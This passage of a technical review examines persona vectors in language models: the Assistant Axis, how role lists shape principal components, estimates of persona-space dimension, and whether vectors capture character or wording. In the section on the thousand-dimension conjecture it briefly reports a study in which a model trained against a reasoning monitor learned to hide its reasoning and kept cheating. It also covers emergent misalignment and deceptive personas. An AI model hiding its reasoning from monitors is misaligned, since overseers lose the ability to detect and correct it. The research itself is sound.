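Lu and colleagues argue that the trait PC1 supports their interpretation of the role PC1, because one end has traits that developers encourage in an assistant and the other has traits they discourage. This is suggestive, but a model that separated pleasant traits from unpleasant ones would produce much the same component even if it had no special representation of the assistant. The cosine similarities between the Assistant Axis and the individual trait vectors are more direct evidence. In Qwen, "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible"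 are towards the assistant end, and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" are towards the other.

The results differ somewhat with a different set of traits. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a PCA of 385 trait directions in which PC1 explains 37% of the variance and concerns intellectual refinement and competence, while PC2 explains 22% and concerns interpersonal warmth. These match the two main dimensions in people's judgments of personality. "Competent" and "warm" both describe the assistant, but here they belong to separate components.

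### How the list of roles shapes PC1

The component names are interpretations. Lu and colleagues chose them by inspecting the roles at each end with help from a language model, and they put question marks after their labels for PC3. The same roles often fit other labels. Qwen's PC2 has swarms and hives at one end and procrastinators and teenagers at the other, which could be labeled either "collective to individual" or "nonhuman to human". PC1 could equally well be labeled "analytical to expressive". The role called "assistant" isn't among the top five at the assistant-like end of PC1 in any of the three models. In Gemma it is among the top five on PC3 instead, alongside teachers and tutors.

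A more basic problem is that the mix of roles affects which direction comes first. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the roles belongs to one group, and the average of that group lies a distance $\delta$ from the average of the others. The gap between them contributes

$$p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

to the variance along the line that joins the two averages. A group that makes up half the list contributes $0.25\,\delta^2$, while one that makes up 5% contributes $0.0475\,\delta^2$. The small group would have to be about 2.3 times as far away to have the same effect. A list with many professionals and many mythical beings is therefore likely to have a PC1 that separates them, even if the model represents other differences just as strongly.

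Lu and colleagues developed their 275 roles with Claude Sonnet 4, which is itself an assistant. They say the list is probably incomplete, but argue that it must capture important parts of persona space because relatively few components explain most of the variation. This argument isn't convincing, because the low number of components describes only the roles on the list, not the kinds of role missing from it.

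The clearest evidence that the choice of roles affects PC1 comes from *The Granularity Axis*, which uses the same 240 questions with 75 social roles in five levels, ranging from individuals, such as a worried parent, through hospital administrators to the president of the World Bank. PC1 for these roles runs from individuals to institutions. The average role vector for the two highest levels minus the average for the two lowest has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 with PC1 in all four models tested. In one of them, Qwen 3 32B, which Lu and colleagues also studied, PC1 explains 46% of the variance at the middle layer.

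The default assistant lies nearest the middle level of this PC1 in three models and nearest the second-highest level in Llama 3.1 8B, rather than at the edge. The cosine similarity between the individual-to-institution axis and the Assistant Axis is only 0.23 in one of the two smaller models and 0.35 in the other. The choice of roles is the obvious explanation for the two studies' different results, although the studies also differ in their prompts and in how they filtered answers.

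The 75 roles were spread along the social scale by design, so a PC1 that follows that scale is close to what the formula predicts and doesn't establish that social scale is the main axis of persona space. The label is better supported than Lu and colleagues' labels because five people sorted the roles into levels from descriptions alone, agreed closely with one another, and matched the original levels for 88% of the roles.

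Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, obtained another PC1 from a narrower list of personas. They used eight deceptive personas, such as "spin doctor", seven honest ones, such as "whistleblower", and a default assistant. In Llama 3.2 3B, PC1 separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones, and the default lay near the honest group. For a second list, of five sycophantic and five non-sycophantic personas, PC1 also separated the two groups. Both results held in a larger Llama model. One would expect PC1 to separate two opposed groups of roughly equal size as long as the model represents the difference between them at all.

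The makeup of Lu and colleagues' data may also favour the assistant reading. Qwen's 463 vectors come from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles have both a "fully" and a "somewhat" vector. The two versions of a role probably differ mainly in how far the model has left its assistant identity, so including both adds variance along PC1. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama has only 377 vectors but a very similar PC1. Running PCA on the "fully" vectors alone would show how much the paired vectors matter.

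### Is the assistant a single direction?

Projecting a persona onto the Assistant Axis reduces it to one number. Lu and colleagues report that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, although a model playing the demon is more likely to give harmful answers. They also call the assumption that the assistant corresponds to a linear direction "likely flawed". A model may represent part of the character nonlinearly, and part may be encoded in its weights without appearing in its activations.

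A model can also depart from the assistant in different ways, such as playing a persona or writing about a character. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma 3 4B when it answered as itself, played one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and wrote a story about a character. After filtering out features that were rare, common to all three situations or tied to particular wording, they counted those shared by two situations. At an early, a middle and a late layer, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the role-played personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with story characters.

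On this evidence, a model playing a janitor keeps many of the assistant's features, while a model narrating a janitor's story keeps very few. Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B, though with only four personas and deliberately emotional conversations. A single axis could place the role-played and fictional janitors at different distances from the assistant, but it would not show that the role-played janitor keeps features that the fictional one lacks.

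The direction also changes with the language of the conversation. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. Its cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743. Sampling noise explains little of the difference. If the English and Swahili axes were identical, noise would lower their measured similarity to only about 0.93, based on how well repeated runs agreed in each language.

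Languages that are more common on the web generally had axes more similar to the English one, perhaps because the model has learned more from them about what an assistant is like. Chinese was an exception. It had the longest axis, meaning that the default assistant was especially far from the average role, but the cosine similarity between its axis and the English one was only 0.621. Yoo and colleagues suggest that rule-following may be a larger part of the assistant's character in Chinese. They looked for the words that each axis makes the model more likely to produce, and "adherence" was among those at the assistant end of the Chinese axis.

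## How many dimensions the persona space has

Published figures for the dimension of persona space range from about two to more than twenty. Most are compatible, because researchers compute different quantities under similar names, using sets of eight to about 2,000 persona vectors. The figures matter to arguments about what personas are. For example, Beckmann and Butlin take low dimensionality as a good sign that persona vectors form a structured space.

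### Counting dimensions from eigenvalues

Suppose PCA finds eight components with the eigenvalues (variances) 52, 20, 10, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1. They add up to 100, so each eigenvalue is also its component's percentage of the total variance.

The simplest count is the number of components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance. Here, reaching 50% takes one component, 70% takes two and 90% takes five. The threshold is a convention, and nothing in the data favours 70%.

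The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $m$. For the list above, it is 100²/3,292, or about 3.0. The largest eigenvalues mostly determine the result because of the squaring. Doubling the first one from 52 to 104 lowers the ratio to 2.0, even though the variation along the other seven directions is unchanged.

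Some researchers use "effective rank" as another name for the participation ratio. Others use it for the exponential of the entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is each eigenvalue's share of the total. The entropy version gives small eigenvalues more influence and equals 4.3 for this list. *The Granularity Axis* uses both statistics and warns against comparing their values.

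Real data show the same spread. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, the first two components account for 59% of the variance among 385 trait vectors. The third accounts for less than 10%, so it takes at least four components to reach 70%. Reaching 90% takes 21. The participation ratio is 5.16, but with two components this large, it could not exceed about 5.5 even if the remaining 41% of the variance were spread over thousands of directions. We can therefore infer very little from a ratio near five about how many small directions there are.

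### The published figures

| Source | Vectors | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 448 role vectors (Gemma), 463 (Qwen), 377 (Llama) | Components for 70% of variance | 4, 8, 19 |
| Lu and colleagues | About 240 trait vectors in each of the same models | Components for 70% of variance | 4, 4, 7 |
| *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* | 385 trait vectors | Participation ratio | 5.16 |
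| *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* | 8 trait-style vectors in each of four models | Participation ratio, under the name "effective rank" | 1.85 to 3.74 |
| *PersonaManifold* | About 2,000 persona vectors in each of three models | Intrinsic dimension | 15 to 23 |

The component counts from Lu and colleagues are low. If Llama's 377 role vectors had equal lengths and pointed in unrelated directions, it would take well over 200 components to reach 70% of the variance. The number of role vectors doesn't explain the differences between models, since Llama has the fewest vectors but needs the most components.

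A larger gap between, say, office workers and mythical beings takes up more of the variance and so lowers the dimension count, even when the model represents every other difference just as clearly. Llama's count is almost five times Gemma's, but that doesn't mean Llama distinguishes almost five times as many kinds of character.

The range of 1.85 to 3.74 comes from *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, which uses a much narrower set of eight personas that correspond to stages of solving a problem, such as interpreter, planner and verifier. Eight vectors can't span more than eight dimensions, and some of these personas are close to synonyms, such as the solver and the verifier, whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The range shows that the eight vectors overlap a good deal, but it doesn't indicate how many dimensions a broader list that includes pirates and ghosts would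 need.

Some studies choose the number of dimensions in advance instead of measuring it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fixes the number at four and extracts a persona subspace of that size for each of four subject areas, in a model whose activations have 5,120 dimensions. The subspaces overlap by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces. This is good evidence that the four areas share persona directions, but it doesn't show how many dimensions the persona space has.

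### How noise and centring change the count

Sampling noise raises the count because it spreads over many directions. Suppose personas differ along four equally important directions. Three of them are enough to explain 70% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 4. Now add noise that makes up 40% of the total variance, spread evenly over 300 other directions. The four real directions now hold only 60%, so reaching 70% also takes 75 noise directions, at about 0.13% each. That brings the count to 79 components, while the participation ratio rises only to 11.

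Averaging over more answers reduces this effect. Some of Llama's 19 components could be noise, especially since a role vector may be an average of as few as ten answers. One could test this by computing each role vector twice, from separate halves of the answers, and keeping only the components that appear both times.

Centring can change the figure even more. Take $K$ vectors of equal length in which every pair has the same cosine similarity $c$. Without centring, their participation ratio is

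$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,c^2}$$

Eight vectors of equal length with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.5 have a participation ratio of 2.9. Centring removes the component they share and leaves seven directions with equal variance, so the ratio rises to 7 even though the personas are the same.

Centring matters for the eight problem-solving personas, because *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* defines effective rank on uncentred vectors. In its Llama-based model, which has the lowest effective rank, the average absolute cosine similarity between the vectors is 0.55. If the vectors had equal lengths, that similarity alone would keep the effective rank below about 2.6. According to the paper, building every vector from the same prompt template can lower the effective rank.

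Centring hardly matters for the 385 trait vectors, because their mean is only 6.8% as long as the vectors are on average. One reason the mean is so short is that each vector's sign is arbitrary (the scale could run from cold to warm or warm to cold), so shared components tend to cancel.

Centring helps show whether training has changed how personas are arranged relative to one another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* measures the centred participation ratio of 1,000 prompted personas in Qwen3-235B before and after further training on insecure code, which tends to make models misbehave on unrelated topics too. If this training had moved every persona equally far in a "dark" direction, the ratio would have stayed the same. At the final layer, the ratio fell by 10.5%, about seven percentage points more than after similar training on secure code. However, the difference averaged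 only about half a point across all 94 layers, and each kind of training was run only once, so the result is suggestive at best.

### Intrinsic dimension

PCA counts straight directions, so it assigns two dimensions to a ring of personas. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe position locally, which is one for a ring.

Levina and Bickel's 2004 method estimates it from distances between neighbours. In $m$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^m$. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a plane and multiplies it by eight in ordinary space. If $T_j$ is the distance from a point to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

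$$\hat m = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

For example, typical distances to four neighbours on a line are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which give an estimate of 1.3. On a plane, typical distances are 1, √2, √3 and 2. Every logarithm is half as large, so the estimate doubles to 2.5. Four neighbours give only a rough estimate, so researchers use more and average over all the points.

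The Marchenko–Pastur test works from eigenvalues instead. Even pure noise produces unequal eigenvalues in a finite sample, and the test asks which ones are too large to be noise. For $n$ points with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $p$ directions, nearly all the nonzero eigenvalues fall between

$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \sqrt{p/n}\right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma^2\left(1 + \sqrt{p/n}\right)^2$$

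The estimated dimension is the number of eigenvalues above the upper limit. With 300 directions, this limit is about 7.5 times the noise variance for 100 points and 1.9 times for 2,000 points, so a larger sample can reveal weaker directions. The formula assumes equally strong noise in every direction, which is doubtful for language model activations.

*PersonaManifold* applies both methods to about 1,500 short persona descriptions and 500 literary characters. For each persona, it averages the activation at the last token of the answer over 40 questions and subtracts the average under a neutral prompt, which leaves the distances between personas unchanged. It then uses PCA to keep the 200 to 500 components needed to explain 99% of the variance. Within that space, the estimated intrinsic dimension is 20 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B, 17 to 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and 15 to 17 for Mistral-7B, depending on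 the layer and method. The two methods' estimates never differ by more than one.

For the same personas, local estimates give about 20 dimensions and the 99% threshold gives several hundred. The difference could come from curvature, noise, or weak directions that only the 99% threshold includes.

The intrinsic dimension is higher than the four components Lu and colleagues needed for Gemma. This is possible because a 70% threshold discards weak directions, and nearest neighbours can still spread out along them. If all directions were counted, the number of components could not be lower than the intrinsic dimension, since bending a surface can only add straight directions. For example, if points are spread evenly over a strip 100 units long and 1 unit wide, one component holds 99.99% of the variance, but points much closer together than the strip's width are still spread over two dimensions.

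The range of 15 to 23 is probably less exact than the agreement between methods suggests. In other parts of its analysis, *PersonaManifold* uses neighbourhoods with five times as many personas as dimensions, or about 100 out of 2,000. If points fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the nearest 5% to the centre extend 86% of the way to the edge, so neighbourhoods of that size are hardly local. Points near the edge lack neighbours on one side, which lowers the estimate, while leftover noise raises it. The data do support a figure well above the five dimensions of the standard "Big Five" model of human personality, the model the paper uses for comparison.

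### The share of activation variance in ordinary chat

The role components from Lu and colleagues cover 19.4% to 33.6% of the activation variance in ordinary chat, but this figure isn't comparable to the 70% threshold. The threshold is a share of the variance between role vectors, which are averages that remove most of what distinguishes one answer from another. The chat figure is a share of all the variance between individual answers. Persona space could cover most of that variance or almost none of it, whether it had four dimensions or 400.

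The percentage also doesn't measure how much of the model's activity is about personas. A request to debug a program may move activations along the same direction as an instruction to play an engineer, without any change of character. Some of the percentage would also arise by chance. If the figure includes all 377 to 463 components, the same number of random directions would cover about 5% to 10% of evenly spread activations, and real activations are far from evenly spread. A better comparison would be the same number of directions computed from topic averages instead of role averages.

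### The thousand-dimension conjecture

In *Thousand-dimensional structure*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Resolution, Africa and Irving (2026) suggest that perhaps about a thousand dimensions could describe how a model's behaviours are coupled. They start from experiments in which training a model on one behaviour, such as writing insecure code, changes its other behaviours. A model trained on seemingly unrelated text from another model can also pick up that model's preferences. They attribute these effects to correlations between human behaviours in the pretraining data, where someone who writes malicious code is more likely to be malicious in other ways.

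Africa and Irving hope the persona space is low-dimensional because modern models have trillions of parameters, and nobody knows enough about alignment to specify a trillion numbers. If models differed only along a line from good to evil, developers would have to get only that one dimension right. Africa and Irving don't believe it is that simple, but a thousand dimensions would still be manageable. Developers could align a model with fewer training examples and tolerate more errors in them. Africa and Irving also hope that, because companies use existing models to produce training data for new ones, a good enough starting point in this space would lead over successive generations to an aligned superintelligence.

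They worry that developers will find a thousand dimensions, correct the model's behaviour along all of them, and push the bad behaviour into another thousand that nobody is measuring. They cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained against a monitor that read its reasoning learned to hide that reasoning and kept cheating. They therefore favour "gentle measurement", which keeps training pressure off the signals developers use to see what a model is doing. Some of a model's goal-directed behaviour may also not belong to any persona, in which case correcting the persona might not affect it.

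The number 1,000 is a guess at a quantity that could be anywhere between one and a trillion, not an estimate from data. It refers to how behaviours change together when developers train a model differently, rather than to role vectors, so the counts of 4, 8 and 19 neither support nor refute it. But those components leave out 30% of the variance among roles, which makes the worry more concrete. A tendency to deceive in rare circumstances might account for a tiny share of the variance and still matter more than the difference between bards and consultants.

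### Data that could separate few from many

A small set of personas can't show how many dimensions the persona space has. If personas varied equally along $D$ directions, $N$ randomly chosen ones would have a participation ratio of about $ND/(N + D)$. With eight personas, the ratio would be 5.7 for 20 directions and 7.9 for 1,000, a difference that is easy to miss. With 400 personas, the ratios would be 19 and 286.

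Real directions are not equally important, so a single ratio from a large set isn't enough either. It would be more informative to track how many components are needed to explain 70%, 90% and 99% of the variance as personas from varied sources are added, using the same questions and number of answers for each persona. Curves that level off would suggest few dimensions, while 90% and 99% curves that keep rising would suggest many, provided the added directions also appear in vectors from a separate set of answers.

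Researchers could run a harder test by computing components from occupations alone and measuring how much of the variation among literary characters they explain. They could also check whether the first 20 components predict how a persona behaves in unfamiliar situations, and whether adding the next 200 improves the predictions for rare, harmful behaviour. A clear improvement would show that the later components matter even though they explain little variance.

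One reader of Africa and Irving's essay asked whether persona space would stay low-dimensional in larger models. The counts from Lu and colleagues rise with size, from 4 at 27 billion parameters to 8 at 32 billion and 19 at 70 billion, but the three models come from different companies. Llama, the largest of the three, also has the highest intrinsic dimension in *PersonaManifold*, where all three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so model family may matter as much as size. Separating the two effects would require testing several sizes of one family with the same personas and questions.

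Testing the thousand-dimension conjecture would require a different kind of data, namely a large table of scores for differently trained models on many behaviours. Scores from two hundred models could show at most 199 dimensions of variation between them, so the test would need well over a thousand models and at least as many distinct measures of behaviour.

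## Whether the vectors record the persona or the wording of its answers

Because role vectors are averages over whole answers, they reflect vocabulary, topic, tone and length as well as character. A pirate's answers mention ships and use words like "matey", while a judge's are longer and more formal. Those differences alone would give the two roles different vectors, even if the model represented nothing about pirates or judges as characters. The axes and dimension counts that researchers compute from role vectors could then describe kinds of text instead of kinds of character.

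Giving every role the same questions only partly separates the persona from the wording, because the model still words its answers differently in each role. Filtering the answers may make this problem worse, since a judge model is more likely to accept an answer from the pirate role if it is written in pirate speech.

A persona vector can reasonably reflect some wording, because a persona such as a pirate is partly defined by how it talks. It is harder to determine whether the vector also captures something that would remain if the words were the same. A developer who wants to detect a deceptive persona needs to know this, because a good deceiver's answers read like anyone else's.

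### The comparison between base and instruct Gemma

Lu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether persona space exists before post-training. They used Gemma 2 27B, which is available both as a base model and as an instruct model, the version post-trained to follow instructions. They took the answers that the instruct model had written in each role, ran the same text through the base model, and computed the role vectors and principal components again. (Directions in these two models are comparable because one started as a copy of the other.)

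The top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the instruct model's, and the two models' vectors for the same role always had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The default assistant again fell at one end of PC1. Lu and colleagues infer that the axes are probably present in base models and come from the pretraining data.

A simpler explanation is that both models processed the same text. If a role vector mostly encodes nautical words and exclamation marks, two closely related models should produce similar vectors from the same pirate answers. The base model never had to role-play in this experiment. The results can't show whether its activations represented a pirate speaker, as one would expect if pretraining teaches models about characters, or only the words.

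The 0.99 similarity between the two models' role vectors is weak evidence. Lu and colleagues define role vectors as plain averages and mention subtracting the mean only as a step before PCA, so the 0.99 most likely comes from uncentred vectors, which include the large component that all roles share. If that component were ten times as long as the role-specific ones, the cosine similarity would be 100/101, or 0.990, even if the role-specific components in the two models were unrelated. A useful baseline would be the similarity between different roles, such as the instruct model's ghost and the base model's lawyer. If that is also about 0.99, the similarity between the two ghost vectors is no evidence that their role-specific components match.

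The principal components are better evidence because PCA works on centred vectors. They also support the suspicion about the 0.99. If the centred vectors had agreed that closely, PCA would have had almost the same input in both models, and PC1 would probably have matched better than 0.93, which is an angle of about 22°. For PC2 and PC3 the angles are about 30° and 34°. These are strong matches in a space with thousands of dimensions, but Lu and colleagues' description of the components as "nearly identical" goes too far. On each component, only three of the ten most extreme roles are the same in both models. (The columns of the table that lists them appear to be swapped, but this doesn't affect the count.)

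Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided the problem by having a base model write its own text for their "evil" vectors. Without steering, the average evil score was 1.6. Vectors from character descriptions raised it by 12.8 points on average, those from narrated stories by 12.2 and those from dialogues by 9.9. Because no assistant wrote the text, these vectors are good evidence that pretraining produces some trait directions, but not that it produces the main axes of a space of several hundred roles.

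### Removing a persona by iterative nullspace projection

Another approach is to delete everything that identifies the persona from the activations and examine what is left. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection, which works in a loop:

1. Collect activations with and without the persona, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. Its weights form a vector $w$, the direction it relies on.
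2. Remove the component along $w$ from every activation by multiplying it by $P = I - ww^\top/\|w\|^2$.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until the classifier does no better than chance.

The removed directions together span the persona subspace, and whatever remains counts as content. One round of removal is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the same information. If pirates use both nautical words and exclamation marks, the next classifier can still identify them by their exclamation marks after the direction for nautical words is removed.

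*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* applies the loop to six personas, using 350 maths problems with and without an instruction such as "You are an assistant that uses emoji". The loop had to remove 18 to 23 directions per persona in Llama-3-8B, and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B, to reach chance. The table shows how much of each persona remained in Llama's content part. The first three columns of figures give the accuracy of classifiers trained to detect the persona, where chance is 0.5. The RBF classifier and the small neural network can draw curved boundaries. The last column gives the fraction of the mean difference's length that remained, where the mean difference is the average with the persona minus the average without it.

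| Persona | Linear | RBF | Neural network | Mean difference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.499 | 0.726 | 0.644 | 15.6% |
| Capital letters | 0.489 | 0.749 | 0.710 | 15.8% |
| Frustrated | 0.507 | 0.763 | 0.630 | 13.4% |
| Emoji | 0.553 | 0.760 | 0.743 | 25.3% |
| Chinese | 0.490 | 0.789 | 0.766 | 11.5% |
| Indian culture | 0.516 | 0.727 | 0.689 | 16.2% |

The linear separation is nearly complete. The remaining mean difference is also a weak signal of the persona, with an AUC of 0.545 to 0.607. But the RBF classifier still identifies the persona about three times in four, so the content part contains considerable information about it.

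A more basic limitation is that the activations are averaged over the input, which includes the persona instruction, so a classifier can succeed by detecting the word "emoji" in the prompt. The method therefore separates the activations of prompts with the instruction from those without it, which is not the same as separating a character from its wording. Several of the personas, such as writing in capitals, are also only styles.

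Repeated removal can also delete too much. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds of repeated removal with a single projection that removes the mean difference between two groups of word vectors. The single projection hid the attribute from linear classifiers about equally well and disturbed other relationships between words less. In the emoji persona, the first direction accounts for 58% of the squared length of the mean difference, and all 22 directions account for 90%.

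The later directions may be specific to the training questions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop to a direction in Gemma-3-27B that predicts which tasks the model prefers. Removing several directions barely reduced the accuracy of new probes on familiar topics, but accuracy on topics left out of training collapsed after the first removal. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the later directions encode quirks of particular topics. Their result concerns preferences, but it suggests that a classifier finding 18 to 36 directions in a set of maths problems may not show that a persona occupies that many. The emoji subspace lost 77% of its range of control over the model's output when the task changed from maths to general instructions, though other personas transferred better.

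### Variation within a persona

Averaging over many questions can also hide differences in how one persona behaves from one situation to another. Write the average activation of persona $p$ on topic $t$ as

$$h_{p,t} = \mu + a_p + b_t + c_{p,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_p$ is the effect of the persona on every topic, $b_t$ is the effect of the topic on every persona, and $c_{p,t}$ is the effect specific to their combination. For example, a strict teacher might be gentle when the topic is grief. If all personas answer the same questions, centring removes $b_t$. Averaging over topics then keeps $a_p$ but loses the pattern in $c_{p,t}$.

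Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Static Personas* that the neuron activity associated with a trait varies widely by topic. They prompted Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B to show high or low levels of each Big Five trait while answering questions on 30 topics. For each trait and topic, they found the MLP neurons whose rate of activity differed by more than ten percentage points between the high and low prompts, then ran PCA on those neurons' activity. The largest distance between two topics within one trait was comparable to the distance between different traits, and similar topics lay close together.

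If this holds for persona vectors, a single average for "extraverted" is far from many of the answers it summarises. But the measurement probably exaggerates the variation. The difference between the prompts determines which neurons are included, but the values that go into PCA are raw rates of activity over the answer's tokens. Answers about fashion contain fashion words, so the distances include the topic effect $b_t$ as well as $c_{p,t}$. Comparing the largest of many distances within a trait with typical distances between traits also makes the variation within a trait look relatively larger.

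Wei and colleagues also found that answers from the same topic form tight clusters, but they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate the groups it is given. There is also some behavioural evidence. When they steered Llama towards or away from neuroticism, questions about history and nostalgia scored 1.6 standard deviations below average. However, the 90 questions covered 30 topics, so each topic's score is based on about three questions.

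Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, comes closer to isolating the combination effect. Xu compared four prompts: a neutral persona with a neutral task, a persona alone, a task alone, and both together. If $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_Y$ are the changes that the persona and the task cause separately, and $\Delta_{XY}$ is the change they cause together, then the combination effect is

$$\Delta_{XY} - \Delta_X - \Delta_Y$$

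Two small models were tested with eight personas, such as an engineer and a chef, and six tasks. Around the start of the answer, the median cosine similarity between the joint effect of a persona and a task, $\Delta_{XY}$, and the sum of their separate effects, $\Delta_X + \Delta_Y$, ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. The persona and task effects were largely separate, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B. A single vector per persona is therefore a reasonable first approximation there. But at a cosine of 0.82, about a third of the joint effect's squared length lies outside the direction of the sum, so a persona's effect could still vary a good deal with the situation.

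### Designs that reduce the confound

The most direct remedy is to keep the text fixed and change only the prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Qwen2.5-14B generates one answer under a neutral prompt and then processes it under two other prompts. One describes the answer's author as a writer who gives dangerously reckless guidance, and the other as one who gives carefully cautious guidance. A check confirms that the answer's tokens are identical in both passes, so the difference between the two average activations can't come from the words of the answer.

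The difference can still come from the prompts, which differ in content and sometimes in length. Part of it might also reflect how unexpected the answer is, since a neutral answer fits a cautious writer better than a reckless one. To test whether the result was just style, the study compared the persona subspace with subspaces built from other contrasts, such as formal against casual. The persona subspace had an overlap of 0.182 with the style subspace and 0.097 with a topic subspace, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.002. About 82% of the persona subspace therefore lies outside the style subspace, although the two are clearly related.

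Lu and colleagues also held the text fixed, but across models instead of across personas. Combining the two designs would give a much better test of the pretraining claim. Researchers could give base and instruct Gemma the same neutral answers, preceded by descriptions of different characters, and check whether the same axes appear in both models. The Qwen study can't be used to test this because it covers only an instruct model.

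Gilg and colleagues provide further evidence that a persona changes how a model represents the same words. They gave Gemma prewritten responses to 500 harmful requests and 500 matching benign ones, and scored each response with their preference probe. Harmful responses scored 4.52 lower than benign ones under the default assistant, but 1.15 higher under an evil persona. As a control, they trained a probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns a conversation into a vector representing its content. This probe scored harmful responses lower in both cases, even though the encoder also received the persona prompt. The conversation's content, at least as this encoder represents it, therefore doesn't explain the reversal.

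Measuring activations before the answer begins also excludes the answer's wording, but it captures only part of the persona. Xu removed the persona effect from Gemma-2-2B's activation at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. The model still used words typical of the persona in 15 of 24 answers, compared with 16 without the intervention and 1 when the prompt contained no persona. As the model writes, attention keeps drawing information from the persona description, so no single position holds all of it.

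Testing on new questions and topics is the easiest precaution to add to existing studies. The preference probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's actual preferences on new tasks and at 0.83 on topics left out of training, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on familiar topics. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' occupational vectors passed a similar test. However, these tests don't rule out that the vectors record style, because a model playing a pirate will use pirate wording on new topics too.

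The studies with the strongest controls use few personas. The Qwen study makes one contrast, between reckless and cautious authors, and Gilg and colleagues use seven personas. These studies can't establish whether the axis from ghosts to consultants would still appear if the model read the same text under all 275 roles. Testing this would take only one set of neutral answers for the model to read under each role's prompts, with no judge and no new answers for each role.

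## Why similarity, variance and decodability can disagree

Researchers can test whether a model keeps its personas separate by checking whether activations from the same persona are nearest neighbours, whether personas differ along the directions of greatest variance, or whether a linear probe can tell them apart. These tests can disagree on the same activations even when the measurements are correct. Maps of persona space are mostly based on neighbours or variance, while persona detectors are usually probes, so findings about one are often poor evidence about the other.

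### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first depends on the persona and is −1 for a judge and 1 for a pirate. The second depends on something irrelevant, such as the topic, and has a standard deviation of about 10. Four conversations with each persona might give these points:

| Judge | Pirate |
|---|---|
| (−1, −14) | (1, −12) |
| (−1, −4) | (1, −6) |
| (−1, 6) | (1, 4) |
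| (−1, 12) | (1, 14) |

Each point's nearest neighbour is the other point in its row, 2.8 units away. The closest point with the same persona is always at least 6 units away, so a nearest-neighbour classifier gets all eight wrong. The variance is 98 along the second coordinate and 1 along the first, so PC1 is the topic and explains 99% of the variance. Keeping only PC1 therefore discards the persona. A linear probe that uses the sign of the first coordinate gets all eight right.

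The neighbours mix here partly because there are so few points. With thousands of conversations, every judge would have another judge on almost the same topic right beside it. In a real model, more data helps much less because irrelevant variation can spread over thousands of directions. If two personas differ by $\delta$ along one direction, and there is independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ along each of $m$ directions, the expected squared distance between two activations is

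$$2m\sigma^2 \ \text{(same persona)}, \qquad 2m\sigma^2 + \delta^2 \ \text{(different personas)}$$

If two persona means are $\delta = 2$ apart and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 1$ in each of $m = 1{,}000$ dimensions, the expected squared distance between two activations is 2,000 when they share a persona and 2,004 when they don't. But the squared distance varies by about 90 from one pair to another, so nearest neighbours are almost random with respect to persona. A probe along the right direction still has an AUC of 0.92. Biologists have the same problem when they compare skulls or faces by the positions of many marked points. As *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics* explains, each extra point adds measurement error, which increases the distance between two specimens even if their anatomy is the same.

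A probe's weights can also point in a different direction from the difference between the personas. If the persona moves activations along (1, 0) and the topic moves them along (1, 1), the best probe direction is (1, −1), because the topic has no effect along it. This is 45° away from the difference between the personas. The angle between the weights of two persona probes is therefore a poor measure of the angle between the personas.

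### Thirty personas in three chat models

Sun and colleagues compared similarity, variance and decodability on the same activations, and their probes identified personas much better than cosine neighbours did. Their 30 personas varied in formality, expertise, emotion and field. For each model, they generated 600 conversations, four per persona on each of five topics, and recorded the activation at the last token before each of the 15 assistant turns. They put all turns from a conversation into either the training data or the test data, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a conversation used in training.

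They then looked for neighbours within two subspaces. One was supervised, spanned by ten directions taken from the weights of a probe trained on the training conversations. The other had the same number of dimensions but came from PCA. The table gives the AUC for the probe and for cosine neighbours in the full space, followed by the advantage of neighbours in the supervised subspace over those in the PCA subspace.

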